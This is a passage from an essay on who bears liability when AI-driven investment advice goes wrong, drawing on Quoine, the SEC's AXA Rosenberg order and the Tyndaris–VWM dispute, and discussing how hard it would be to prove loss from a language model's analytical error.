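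None of these cases decides who pays when a real AI analyst that was honestly described gives bad advice. A fund that sued its adviser over such advice would have to argue from older cases about programs that worked quite differently.

### What regulators and courts punished

The Singapore courts held Quoine liable for breach of contract, and the SEC based its cases on misleading statements, inaction and poor controls. VWM similarly based its counterclaim on what Tyndaris had said about K1. Neither the SEC nor the Singapore courts made anyone pay simply because a forecast was wrong.

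Four cases cannot show how often investors go uncompensated. When an honest adviser's model performs badly, clients have little reason to sue and regulators have little reason to investigate, so these losses seldom appear in public records. In total, they may well be much larger than the losses in these cases.

Punishing firms for weaknesses they knew about could also discourage them from looking for any, since an adviser that never tests its AI analyst has no bad results to explain. The AXA Rosenberg order reduces this incentive because the SEC treated the lack of proper checks as a breach in itself. However, the rules do not specify how much checking is enough for a language model.

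The amount of a loss would also be harder to prove. AXA Rosenberg's model had a specific error in its code, so economists could estimate what the portfolios would have earned without it. If a language model is given Norfield's covenant but its analysis doesn't take it into account, there is no faulty line of code to correct. The fund could rerun the analysis with the covenant repeated next to the question, but the answers would vary from run to run, and the adviser could argue that a competent analyst might also have kept the shares.
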